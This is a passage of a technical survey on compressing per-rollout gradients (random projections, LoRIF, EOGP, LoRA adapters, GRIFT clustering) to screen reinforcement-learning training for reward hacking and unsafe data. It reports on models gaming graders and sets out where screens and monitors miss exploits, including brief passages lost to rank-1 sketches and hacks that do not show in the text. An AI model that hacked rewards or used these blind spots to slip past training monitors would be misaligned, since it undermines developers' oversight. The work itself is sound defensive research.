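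For Llama-3.1-8B, with 256 numbers kept per layer, FactGraSS compressed gradients at 72,218 tokens per second on one H200, and LoGRA at 27,292. The headline figure of 165% faster comes from these rates, which cover only the compression step. With the time to compute and save the gradients included, FactGraSS processed 8,584 tokens per second and LoGRA 7,307, a gain of about 17%.

The accuracy results are harder to interpret. On GPT-2 small, with 4,096 numbers per layer, FactGraSS had a linear datamodeling score of 0.236 and LoGRA 0.234. A random subset of weights with no projection did as well, at 0.239. On a small model that generates music, however, the random subset scored 0.15, GraSS 0.34 and TRAK's transform 0.40. Hu and colleagues call the effectiveness of random subsets surprising and leave the explanation to future work.

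If FactGraSS picks 256 inputs and 256 outputs of the 4,096 by 14,336 layer, it covers one weight in 896. This is enough when an example's effect is spread over the whole layer, as it seems to be in GPT-2. But a screen using this sketch would most likely miss a behaviour that depended on a few particular weights, and the retraining score wouldn't reveal the omission because it averages over ordinary text. One advantage of random subsets over projections is that each stored number still belongs to a known weight, so Adam's rescaling can still be applied.

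### Keeping the largest component

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, start from LoGRA's projected matrix and compress it again. They approximate it by a single column times a single row, *uvᵀ*, chosen to match the matrix as closely as possible. For the 128 by 128 example, 16,384 numbers become 128 + 128 = 256. A rank-*c* version keeps the *c* largest components and stores *c* times as many numbers. The software finds *u* and *v* by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the matrix until it settles on the dominant direction. To compare two examples, it multiplies two short inner products:

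$$\langle u_1v_1^{\top},\,u_2v_2^{\top}\rangle=(u_1\cdot u_2)(v_1\cdot v_2)$$

The paper reports experiments on fine-tuning data for two large models, with 2.2 million examples of up to 1,024 tokens for Olmo 3 7B and 3.8 million of up to 512 tokens for Apertus 70B. Li and colleagues could not retrain such large models many times, so they used a tail-patch score. For each of 1,000 queries, they trained the model for one more step on the highest-scoring examples and measured how much more probable the queried answer became. The bytes per example below are the reported totals divided by the number of examples.

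| Model and method | Per example | Tail-patch score | Scoring 1,000 queries | Indexing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, LoGRA | 800 KB | 0.55% | 782 s | 68 hours |
| Olmo 7B, rank 1, same projection | 39 KB | 0.50% | 36 s | 68 hours |
| Olmo 7B, rank 1, larger projection | 316 KB | 0.99% | 470 s | 72 hours |
| Apertus 70B, LoGRA | 513 KB | 0.18% | 1,088 s | 180 hours |
| Apertus 70B, rank 1 | 94 KB | 0.26% | 223 s | 186 hours |
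| Apertus 70B, rank 1, larger projection | 377 KB | 0.39% | 844 s | 200 hours |

The often-quoted twentyfold saving in storage comes from comparing the first two rows. Indexing used one H200 for the smaller model and two for the larger. LoGRA took nearly as long, so most of the indexing time must have gone into computing the gradients. At 39 KB per rollout, records for the 5.3 million rollouts of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run would fit in about 210 GB, although that run's model is larger and would need longer records.

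The compression discards much of the gradient. In Olmo 7B, the single component accounted for 39% of the squared length of the projected gradient in attention layers and 31% in feed-forward layers. In Apertus 70B, the shares were 74% and 55%. On GPT-2 small, reducing the same large projection to rank 1 lowered the linear datamodeling score from 0.35 to 0.21 and storage from 2,298 GiB to 17 GiB. Li and colleagues accept this loss because the saved storage allows a larger projection, which they found improved accuracy more than a higher rank did. With equal storage on GPT-2 small, LoRIF scored 0.21 and FactGraSS scored 0.10.

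For a safety screen, the trouble is which part gets lost. A random projection blurs all directions equally, but a rank-1 approximation drops the smaller components entirely. Suppose a rollout's gradient at some layer is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

where the 3 comes from thousands of tokens of ordinary calculation and the 1 from a short passage that exploits the grader. The stored version would have an inner product of exactly 0 with a target for the exploit, and no larger number of rollouts would average that error away. Nobody appears to have tested how often this happens. A developer worried about brief passages could use a higher rank, or store separate sketches for segments of the rollout.

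Even so, rank-1 sketches can help identify training data that makes a model less safe. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used a simplified version that stores 64 numbers per layer and covers only the last four blocks of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Eight H100s sketched all 939,343 examples of a fine-tuning dataset in 61 minutes. The researchers clustered 43,469 unsafe responses by their sketches and compared every training example with the cluster centres. They then removed the 20% of the dataset closest to those centres and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the rest. An automated jailbreak succeeded against it 37% of the time, compared with 47.7% after training on the full dataset and 47.3% when a language model chose which 20% to remove.

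Li and colleagues had a language model rate the top-ranked training example for each query. On Olmo 7B, it rated 18% of LoRIF's top matches and 32% of LoGRA's completely irrelevant to the query. Some of these may be correct, because an example can influence an answer without resembling it, but an investigator reading them would have no easy way to tell.

### Choosing the directions from data

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) replaces random directions with learned ones. Its method, EOGP, takes a sample of training gradients, rescales them by the model's curvature, and finds the directions along which they vary most. For each example, it stores only the gradient's sign along each direction (one bit each) and one average magnitude per layer.

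With 2,048 directions per layer, EOGP compresses a gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model from 62.4 GB to 115.6 KB. Creating the compressed record took 0.247 seconds per example on a B200 GPU, slightly less time than LoGRA took. On GPT-2, EOGP predicted the results of retraining better with 96 KB per example than LoGRA, GraSS or LoRIF did with 1,536 KB. On the larger models, Heo and colleagues checked only how closely EOGP's rankings agreed with those from uncompressed influence functions.

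The learned directions take up about 1 GB per layer for the 32-billion-parameter model, which works out to nearly 500 GB for its 448 linear layers. They also depend on the sample used to learn them. A reward hack that first appears after the sample was taken may push the weights in a direction along which the sampled gradients varied little, and EOGP would discard that direction. Random directions don't have this weakness, because they don't favour any behaviour.

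The next table compares the methods on one rollout of 4,000 tokens and the 4,096 by 14,336 layer, at 2 bytes per stored number. The operation counts are calculated. The first three methods also need the layer's gradient, which takes 470 billion operations to compute unless the software already does so.

| Method | Added operations | Stored | What the record preserves | Largest model in the tests above |
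|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense projection | 1,900 billion | 33 KB | All directions, with equal noise | 110,000 weights, with the matrix stored whole |
| TRAK's transform | 1.5 billion | 33 KB | The same | 13 million |
| CountSketch | 0.06 billion | 33 KB | The same | 1.5 billion |
| LoGRA | 19 billion | 33 KB | All directions, with more noise in the worst case | 110 billion |
| FactGraSS | 0.5 billion | 33 KB | A random subset of inputs and outputs | 8 billion |
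| LoRIF, rank 1 | 19 billion | 0.5 KB | The largest component | 70 billion |
| EOGP, 2,048 directions | Takes about as long as LoGRA | 0.3 KB | Signs along learned directions | 32 billion |

CountSketch and LoGRA look like the safer choices for rollouts whose future targets are unknown. At 65,536 numbers per rollout in 16-bit precision, CountSketch would need about 700 GB for 5.3 million rollouts, and storing that much is affordable compared with the cost of such a run. LoRIF and EOGP compress gradients further, which makes most sense for datasets of many millions of examples or when reading the records back for each query becomes too slow.

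### Stored sketches age

The accuracy tests of LoGRA, FactGraSS, LoRIF and EOGP all used fixed datasets and supervised gradients. Li and colleagues, for example, computed every gradient with the finished model. In reinforcement learning, the model changes at every step. A sketch still correctly records what its rollout contributed at the time, but the target gradient may come from a later model, in which the same weights have somewhat different effects. The inner product of the two gradients then no longer estimates the effect of any actual training step.

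No study found so far measures how quickly this happens during reinforcement learning. The nearest evidence is a supervised fine-tuning experiment by Reddy and colleagues on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs with those of such harmful answers. The figures below give the probability that a random insecure program scores higher than a random secure one, so 0.5 is chance.

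| Model that computed the gradients | Before fine-tuning on insecure code | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 0.552 | 0.604 |

Each comparison used the same model to compute the gradients of the programs and the answers, so a mismatch between old and new weights can't explain the low scores before fine-tuning. The gradients showed almost no connection between insecure code and harmful answers until the model had learned it. If reinforcement learning works the same way, the sketches of the rollouts that first taught a behaviour may not show it. An audit would then find the later rollouts that reinforced the behaviour but miss the ones that started it. However, this evidence covers only one behaviour in two models, and the Qwen result is weak even after training.

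Evidence on transfer between models is mixed. With harmful answers written by Qwen as the targets, the fine-tuned Mistral model still separated the programs well, scoring 0.832. The reverse combination scored 0.247, far worse than guessing. Yet the dataset that Reddy and colleagues filtered with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model also made models from two other families harder to jailbreak. The attack's success rate fell from 38% to 30% for a Llama model and from 48% to 41% for an Olmo model. A broad target such as unsafe answers may therefore remain usable after changes in the weights that would make a narrower one useless.

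A developer can limit the mismatch by saving the model's weights at intervals. TracIn, the attribution method behind the inner-product score, also uses a series of checkpoints. Once someone has defined a target, the software computes its gradient at each checkpoint, sketches it with the original random matrix, and compares it only with rollouts from nearby steps. Saving an 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps of a 10,400-step run would take about 1.7 TB of storage. It isn't known whether 100 steps is close enough. EOGP would be awkward to use here, because directions learned at one checkpoint may work poorly at the next, and sketches along different directions can't be compared.

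Matching the checkpoints still gives only a rollout's immediate effect, which later updates may amplify or undo. Liu and colleagues tested a method that follows each example's effect through the subsequent AdamW updates, using gradients and optimiser states recorded at every step. For GPT-2 trained for 16 updates on a fixed set of 512 texts, the method's scores correlated at 0.845 with the results of removing single examples and retraining. In reinforcement learning, removing a rollout would also change what the model writes in every later step, and the stored gradients don't include those for the rollouts it would have written instead.

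## Screening only part of the model or part of the batch

Sketches take up less space than gradients, but the software still has to compute a gradient for every rollout. A developer can reduce that work by measuring gradients for only some of the weights or only some of the rollouts, but the screen can then miss whatever happens in the rest.

### Which weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning changed roughly 5% to 30% of the weights (14% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero). Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, changed 85% to 94%. They also repeated two reinforcement learning runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and got almost the same models.

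Screening only the weights that visibly change in one step would miss nearly all of the small updates that add up over many steps. Miahi and Belilovsky found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% look unchanged afterwards. This happens because training software updates a precise 32-bit copy of the weights but runs the model on a bfloat16 copy, which rounds away small changes. At their learning rate, a weight of 0.02 needs about 20 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changes.

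Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count with a test designed for bfloat16 and found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same. Most of this apparent sparsity vanished when they raised the learning rate. The location of the changes was more stable across five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one block of the network, the weights that changed in both of two runs made up about 58% of those that changed in either, compared with about 43% expected by chance.

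A developer could therefore use an earlier run to choose which weights to screen. The changes also tend to fall in bands along the rows or columns of a matrix, which a GPU can process more efficiently than scattered entries. But the overlap between runs is far from complete, and an exploit absent from the earlier run may depend on weights outside the chosen set.

### The output layer

The output layer converts the model's final vector for each token into probabilities for the next token. It is the easiest layer to screen because screening it needs no backward pass. Its A matrix contains the final vectors, and its G matrix can be computed directly from the predicted probabilities, the tokens the model generated and the advantage.

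In a model with Llama 3 8B's dimensions, the output layer has 525 million weights. Comparing its gradient with a fixed target is calculated to add about 2% to the arithmetic of training. The scores are ready before the backward pass begins, so with a threshold fixed in advance, the software could skip that pass for rejected rollouts.

However, the output layer has only about 7% of the model's weights, and reinforcement learning may change it less than other layers. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most updates occur in the intermediate layers and that the output layer changes much less than it does in supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes are spread fairly evenly across the layers. In either case, most of a rollout's effect is on weights that an output-layer screen doesn't examine.

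The output layer does receive the results of the earlier layers' computation, so its gradient may still reflect how the model reached an answer. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, used this to reward some correct answers more than others. Their method, Gradient-Aligned Reward, works as follows:

1. Run each correct rollout through the model and keep the final vector for each token.
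2. Use the output layer to find how the loss would change with each entry of those vectors.
3. Multiply each vector by its gradient, entry by entry, and average the results over at most 768 tokens.
4. Take the cosine similarity between this average and the one for an expert's solution.
5. Give a bonus to rollouts that score above the average for correct answers to the same question.

For Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, the score compares vectors of only 4,096 numbers. On four A100 GPUs, with 16 rollouts per question, the method made each step 8.3% longer. Zheng and colleagues measured a 37.1% increase for the method from *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (2025), which rewards rollouts whose gradients point in new directions.

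The bonus raised the share of problems that Qwen3-8B solved at the first attempt from 8.0% to 9.2% on a 2026 mathematics competition. Zheng and colleagues also looked at six problems with more than one valid solution method. Rollouts that used the expert's method had an average similarity of 0.45, compared with 0.13 for those that used another method. This is encouraging for a screen, since copying an answer and calculating it are also different methods. But the solutions in this test differed visibly in their text, whereas a reward hack may come with an ordinary-looking derivation.

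The score also differs from the similarity of the output-layer gradients. For example, two answers of one token each could have final vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with loss gradients at those vectors that are also (1, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying each vector by its gradient entry by entry gives (1, 1) for both answers, so their similarity is 1. But the output layer's gradients have an inner product of 0, because the two final vectors are perpendicular. This example contradicts the proof Zheng and colleagues present that the two similarities agree to within constant factors.

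### A reward model's output layer

A reward model has a far smaller output layer, because it produces one number instead of a probability for every possible token. This made the final layer a practical choice for Ono and colleagues after separate gradients for the whole reward model had exhausted their memory. Their method, SignCert-PO, asks how little the reward model would have to change for a rollout's advantage to switch sign. If *h* is the vector that enters the final layer and *h̄* is its average over the group, the smallest such change to that layer's weights has length

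$$\Delta_j=\frac{|\text{advantage}_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

Here the advantage is the reward minus the group's average reward, without division by the standard deviation. If a rollout's vector differs from the average vector by (3, 4), which has length 5, and its advantage is 2, the distance is 2/5 = 0.4. The method reduces the weight in the update of rollouts with small distances, and reverses the sign of the weight for those with the smallest.

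The reward model already computes these vectors, so the method did not slow training. Each step took 7.47 seconds for a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 7.54 without the method. On a summarization task, a separate, larger reward model scored this model's summaries above human-written ones 60% of the time, up from 21% with ordinary training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family showed no improvement, with 66% using the method and 67% with ordinary training.

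Ono and colleagues also checked how well the final layer represents the whole reward model. They randomly perturbed all the reward model's weights and recorded how often each advantage kept its sign. This frequency had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the final-layer distance. Using only the final layer therefore kept much of the information, but the result concerns the gradients of a reward model rather than those of the model being trained.

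### A few layers, or only the normalization layers

Screening a few layers saves more work if they are near the end of the network, because backpropagation starts there. A separate screening pass over the last quarter of the blocks needs the full forward pass but only a quarter of the backward pass. By calculation, that is about half the arithmetic of a complete pass. Screening the first quarter instead takes about three quarters, because the loss gradient has to pass back through all the later blocks first.

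In a single-pass screen, using late layers also lets the software exclude rejected rollouts from the rest of the backward pass once it has scored the last quarter of the layers. It needs to store A and G only for that quarter, which reduces the stored G matrices for a 4,000-token rollout from 11 GB to less than 3 GB.

Choosing a layer because its gradient is fast to compute is a poor approach if the behaviour is in another layer. Wang and colleagues instead chose the five layers in which the model's activations changed most, which made their gradient fingerprints 3.6 times as fast to compute as fingerprints from the whole model. This rule still favours layers in which activations change a lot on ordinary rollouts, and an exploit may use other layers.

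Normalization layers, which rescale activations between the larger layers, are attractive to screen because they are small. A model with Llama 3 8B's dimensions has about 266,000 weights in them, so one rollout's exact gradient for all these layers is about 0.5 MB. Gray's team found that such gradients were sufficient to predict how noisy the whole model's gradients were. They may not be sufficient for vetoing rollouts, because a veto depends on the direction of the gradient, while noise depends on gradient lengths.

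Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning leaves the normalization layers almost unchanged. Rounding may partly explain this. Normalization weights commonly start at 1, and a weight of that size would need about 1,300 steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changed. The layers' gradients may still differ between honest and exploitative rollouts, but no study found so far has tested this.

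### When the trained part is small

A developer can avoid the question of which weights to examine by training only a few of them. LoRA freezes a layer's weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, D with d rows and r columns and U with r rows and p columns. The number r is the adapter's rank. With a constant scaling factor γ, the layer computes A(W + γDU), and the gradients for one rollout are

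$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial D}=\gamma A^{\top}(G\,U^{\top}),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial U}=\gamma (A D)^{\top}G$$

Because W is frozen, these two small matrices contain the rollout's entire gradient for that layer, so a screen that uses them is exact. Training also requires less computation, because the software can skip the gradients of the frozen weights, which account for a third of the arithmetic in full training.

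A rank-1 adapter has d + p weights per layer. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs, that is 18,432 weights instead of 59 million. Across all the linear layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-1 adapter has 2.75 million weights, and a rank-32 adapter has 32 times as many. The table shows the storage at 2 bytes per weight. Its first row uses an even smaller adapter, which researchers tested on a 7-billion-parameter model.

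| Trained part | Weights | One rollout | 512 rollouts | 5.3 million rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest adapter | 13 | 26 bytes | 13 KB | 140 MB |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.75 million | 5.5 MB | 2.8 GB | 29 TB |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 88 million | 176 MB | 90 GB | 940 TB |
| All weights | 8 billion | 16 GB | 8.2 TB | 85 PB |

At rank 1, a single GPU could hold the separate gradients of a whole step, and a thousand target directions would take only 5.5 GB. At rank 32, a step's gradients would need several GPUs, unless the software scored and discarded them one at a time.

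Such small adapters can be enough for reinforcement learning. In experiments by Thinking Machines, rank-1 adapters learned mathematics as well as full training did. *LoRA Without Regret* attributes this to the reward, which carries only about one bit of information per rollout. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each therefore supplies about 320,000 bits, far fewer than the number of weights in a rank-1 adapter. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, even with a similar number of weights.

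Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, training only 13 numbers, which the layers share through fixed random matrices. This raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics from 76% to 91%. Another table in the paper takes a starting score of 88% from other researchers' tests, which would make the gain much smaller. Training 196 numbers produced 87% of the average gain from full training on six mathematics benchmarks. For a related model specialised in mathematics, the reported averages imply only 29%.

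All these tests used mathematics tasks, and *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) says only that LoRA matches full training "in certain cases". So a developer who trains a large model on many tasks at once can't assume that rank 1 will be enough.

Training fewer weights doesn't prevent reward hacking either. An adapter large enough to learn the task may also be large enough to learn an exploit, and a very small adapter can make the two harder to tell apart. With only 13 trained numbers, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.28 in magnitude by chance. If there were only one trained number and it strengthened both calculating and copying, no gradient score could separate the two behaviours. A rank-1 adapter avoids most of this problem because it still has millions of dimensions.

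### Adapters that only measure

A developer who trains all the weights can still attach adapters and compute gradients only for them. The standard setup starts with random numbers in D and zeros in U. The gradient of D is then zero, and the gradient of U is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial U}=\gamma D^{\top}(A^{\top}G)$$

The gradient of an untrained adapter is the layer's full gradient with its input side compressed by a random matrix, so it is another kind of sketch. It has the same weakness as the two-sided projection described earlier. In the worst case, a rank-32 adapter estimates the similarity of two rollouts in a single layer with an error of about 0.18.

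The fact that LoRA can replace full training does not prove that these measurements are exact. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods change weight matrices in structurally different ways. Mukherjee and colleagues found that full reinforcement learning produces changes of nearly full rank, over 99% of the maximum in the models they measured.

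The high rank doesn't contradict the success of rank-1 training, because even tiny changes count towards rank. A diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.001 has rank 2, although the second entry may hardly affect behaviour. But nobody can tell from the rank alone which small components matter. If a developer is willing to use LoRA, training the adapters and screening their exact gradients is safer than training every weight and measuring through adapters.

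The choice of adapter also matters, because some LoRA variants start from a matrix's principal directions, the ones in which its weights have the largest effect. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly avoids those directions, so screening with such an adapter could measure the gradient in the directions that training uses least.

### Rollouts that need no screening

If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group produces no gradient, so the software can skip it. The exception is when the loss has other terms, such as a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which can still produce a gradient. Otherwise, skipping the group saves work at no risk, even if all 16 answers exploit the same flaw. *VeriGate* (2026) calls this lack of gradient "zero-gradient collapse" and describes it as a weakness of GRPO on hard problems.

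The saving depends on how difficult the questions are. If the model answers a question correctly with probability *q*, a group of 16 has identical rewards with probability

$$q^{16}+(1-q)^{16}$$

This is almost zero for a question the model gets right half the time, 19% for one it gets right 90% of the time, and 85% for one it gets right 99% of the time.

Skipping all rollouts with negative advantages would save more work. Zheng and colleagues do something similar by computing gradients only for correct answers, and they estimate that 40% to 70% of rollouts fail the check early in training. Every successful exploit would still be screened, because an exploit succeeds by passing the check. But a model can also learn bad behaviour from failures. If it admits that it could not solve a problem and earns no reward, the gradient from that rollout makes such admissions less likely, and screening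 only successes would miss that gradient.

### Random audits

The simplest way to examine fewer rollouts is to choose them at random. If the software audits a fraction *f* of rollouts and a step contains *m* bad ones, the chance of examining at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^m$$

If 20 rollouts are bad, a random 5% audit has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of including at least one of them. If the gradient score detects only half of the bad rollouts in the audit, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 40%. Running a separate pass on 5% of the rollouts adds about 5% to the training arithmetic, which lengthened the synchronous steps in the earlier table by about 1% or less.

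An audit like this can detect a trend. With 512 rollouts per step, it examines about 2,560 rollouts in 100 steps. If the share of bad rollouts rose from 1% to 4%, an audit with a perfect score would find about 102 of them in that period instead of 26. Vetoing those 102 would still let roughly 1,950 bad rollouts into the updates, about 95% of the total. A single decisive rollout would also have a 95% chance of going unexamined.

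The software can make better use of the same screening budget by choosing rollouts with probability proportional to the absolute value of their advantage. In a group of 16 with one success, the advantages sum to zero, so the success has half of the total absolute advantage and would get half of the group's chance of selection instead of a sixteenth. This favours an exploit that has just begun to work on a hard question, but it would do less to find a behaviour spread across many rollouts with small advantages.

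### A cheap monitor first

Another option is to use a monitor that needs less compute to select which rollouts get a full gradient. In an invented example, a text monitor selects 26 of 512 rollouts, including 16 of the 20 bad ones, and the gradient score recognises 90% of those 16. The screen would then catch about 14 bad rollouts, whereas a random audit of 26 rollouts would include about one. The gradient score can't recover the four bad rollouts that the text monitor missed, because their gradients are never computed in full.

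Those four may be the most important, because they are the hacks that don't show in the text. On programming tasks with leaked answers, Wang and colleagues found that a text monitor had an F1 score of about 10%. F1 combines the share of hacks that a monitor catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A monitor that flagged every answer would score higher than 10% if more than about one answer in twenty were a hack, so this one probably missed most of them. It would be a poor first stage for catching the hacks that gradients should help to find.

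An activation monitor uses the model's internal activations, not just the text, and the forward pass already computes them. Anthropic used one to measure the model's awareness of the grader, and it flagged about 5% of sampled episodes. At that rate, a gradient screen would have to process only about 26 rollouts per step. The monitor would miss any exploit that doesn't produce the internal pattern it detects.

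The output-layer score could also serve as the first stage. The correlation of 0.72 in the reward-model experiment gives a rough idea of how many high-scoring rollouts this would miss, though the result may not carry over. If the output-layer and full scores had that correlation and both followed a normal distribution, computing the full score only for the top 10% by output-layer score would catch about four fifths of the top 1% by full score and miss the rest.

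A small random audit of the rollouts that the first-stage monitor does not flag can reveal such a gap. If the monitor misses four bad rollouts per step, a 1% audit would examine one of them about every 25 steps. That is too few to veto most of them, but over a run of 10,400 steps the audit would examine about 400. If the gradient score can recognise them, that is enough to estimate how much the monitor misses.

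## Turning gradients into a score for each rollout

To decide whether to veto a rollout, the software has to reduce the rollout's gradient, or a sketch of it, to a single score and compare that score with a threshold. If two screens compute the score differently, one can veto a rollout that the other keeps, even when both start from identical gradients.

### Whether to include the advantage

A screen can score either the plain gradient of a rollout's log-probability or that gradient multiplied by the advantage, which is what enters the update. Suppose the target direction for an unwanted behaviour and the plain gradient of one rollout are

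$$V=(1,\,2),\qquad \nabla\log\pi=(3,\,1)$$

Their inner product is 3 + 2 = 5. If the rollout's advantage is +1, the update pushes the model towards the behaviour, so the screen should veto the rollout. If the advantage is −1, the rollout contributes (−3, −1) and scores −5. It pushes the model away from the behaviour, so the screen should keep it. A screen that used the plain gradient would veto the rollout in both cases.

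The plain gradient also causes the opposite error. When a rollout admits failure and earns no reward, its negative advantage means the update discourages such admissions, but the plain gradient omits the advantage, so the rollout looks harmless. Plain gradients are adequate for sorting successful answers by type, because those answers all have positive advantages.

### Inner product or cosine

The inner product estimates how far a rollout moves the model along V. Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors, so it measures only how similar their directions are. It therefore depends on the sign of the advantage but not its size. In the example above, raising the advantage from 1 to 3.9 raises the inner product from 5 to 19.5 but leaves the cosine at 0.71.

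The inner product and the cosine can also rank rollouts differently. Suppose V = (0, 1). A long solution containing a brief exploit might have the gradient (12, 1), and a short answer consisting only of the exploit might have (0, 0.2). The long solution has the larger inner product, 1 against 0.2, but the smaller cosine, 0.08 against 1. A cosine threshold between these two values would remove the short answer and keep the long solution, even though the long solution contributes five times as much to learning the exploit.

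The inner product therefore suits a veto better in principle, but cosine similarity can work better in practice. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the two measures on mathematics problems, half of which had random rewards. Cosine similarity separated the sound problems from the corrupted ones more clearly and led to better training results. A developer could record both, since the only extra quantity the cosine requires is the gradient's norm.

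### Raw gradients or Adam's version

A score can use raw gradients or gradients divided by Adam's scale for each weight. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) writes the two versions of the score, apart from the step size, as

$$g^{\top}V\quad\text{(plain gradient descent)},\qquad g^{\top}P\,V\quad\text{(Adam)}$$

where P is a diagonal matrix of Adam's scaling factors. The factors are positive, but they can still change the sign of the total. Let g = (4, 1) and V = (1, −2), so that the raw score is 4 − 2 = 2. If recent gradients were typically 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, Adam turns g into (1, 2), and the score becomes 1 − 4 = −3. Even the adjusted score doesn't guarantee the sign of the full update, which also includes momentum from earlier steps.

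LESS, a 2024 method for choosing fine-tuning data, scores each example by the cosine between its Adam-adjusted gradient and a query gradient. According to *OptiSelect* (2026), Adam-adjusted gradients consistently selected better data than raw gradients for models trained with Adam. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) found that for models trained with AdamW, attribution based on AdamW was 10% to over 300% more accurate than attribution based on plain gradient descent, and that the reverse held by a similar margin for models trained with plain gradient descent.

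The adjustment can also make scores better at finding related text that is worded differently. Ding and colleagues searched a training set for the passage that a synthetic text was based on, where the two covered similar topics in different words. The original passage ranked 69th on average with Adam-aware scores and 233rd with plain ones.

Rescaling V instead of every gradient works only for the inner product, because the cosine also depends on the length of each rescaled gradient.

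### Clusters instead of a target

A developer who has no target direction can group the gradients and then look at what each group contains. This is how Wang and colleagues detect reward hacking with gradient fingerprints. Their method, GRIFT, works on answers collected from one checkpoint:

1. Find the five layers whose activations differ most from those of the layer before.
2. Attach rank-32 LoRA adapters to the attention matrices of those layers, and compute the plain gradient of each answer's log-probability for the adapters alone.
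3. Project each gradient to 1,024 numbers with a fixed random matrix and scale the result to length 1.
4. Divide these fingerprints into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres so that each fingerprint lies as close as possible to one of them.
5. Inspect the 16 answers nearest each centre, and label the cluster with more genuine solutions as clean and the other as hacking.
6. Score every answer by its squared distances to the clean centre, *d*₊, and the hacking centre, *d*₋:

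$$S=\frac{e^{-d_-}}{e^{-d_+}+e^{-d_-}}$$

An answer that is 1.0 from the clean centre and 0.6 from the hacking centre scores 0.60. A score above 0.5 means the answer is closer to the hacking centre.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues needed to know which answers were hacks. For mathematics and code, where the prompts leaked the answer, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one. They labelled the model's answer genuine if it still solved the problem, and a hack if it succeeded only with the correct leak. The third task, AR-LSAT, consists of multiple-choice logic questions from a law school admission test, where a model can earn the reward by guessing. For these questions, they had GPT-5 judge whether the reasoning supported the answer.

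The table compares GRIFT's approximate F1 scores across checkpoints with those of two other detectors. One is a language model that reads the answers. The other, TRACE, cuts the reasoning short at various points and checks how early the model can give the rewarded answer.

| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Code | 80% | 60% | 10% |

On BigMath, the mathematics dataset, GRIFT scored 77% at step 5, while in the early steps TRACE reached at most 53% and the text monitor at most 43%. Part of GRIFT's advantage over the text monitor may come from the models used, since GPT-5.3 labelled GRIFT's clusters, whereas the monitor was a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters for code and 72 billion for the other tasks.

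Clustering the activations of the same five layers would avoid the backward pass. On BigMath, this did better than clustering text embeddings but not as well as gradients:

| Training step | Gradients | Activations | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

By step 20, 92% of the answers were hacks and all three methods failed. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it splits the hacks between the clusters instead of isolating the few genuine answers. The reported F1 of 0.16 is oddly low, because labelling every answer a hack would give an F1 of 0.96 for hacks. The score may be for genuine answers instead, since labelling every answer genuine would give an F1 of 0.15 for those.

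On AR-LSAT, a third cluster appeared by step 25, and the F1 score fell from 83% to 77%. A live screen would have to detect such changes and relabel its clusters.

### How clean the clean cluster is

F1 scores can look good when hacks are common. When hacks reached 81% of the answers in the code run, a detector that flagged everything would have had an F1 of about 0.90. The contents of each cluster matter more for a veto, so the next table gives the share of genuine answers in each cluster, according to the test with altered leaks.

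| Task | Clean cluster | Hacking cluster |
|---|---|---|
| BigMath, steps 5 to 15 | 75–82% | 23–36% |
| Code, steps 75 to 375 | 55–59% | 9–10% |

If a veto removed the hacking cluster on code, more than 40% of the remaining answers would still be hacks. On BigMath, roughly a quarter to a third of the vetoed answers would be genuine. GPT-5.3 judged 94% to 100% of the answers it inspected in the clean cluster on code to be genuine, far above the true share. It still chose the right cluster because the other cluster looked much worse.

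GRIFT is also slow, with a reported average of 2.82 minutes per answer. At that speed, a step of 512 rollouts would take about a day without parallel hardware. The software was presumably not optimised, since Shu and colleagues needed only 0.12 seconds for a full backward pass on a somewhat smaller model.

### What the fingerprints achieved as a filter

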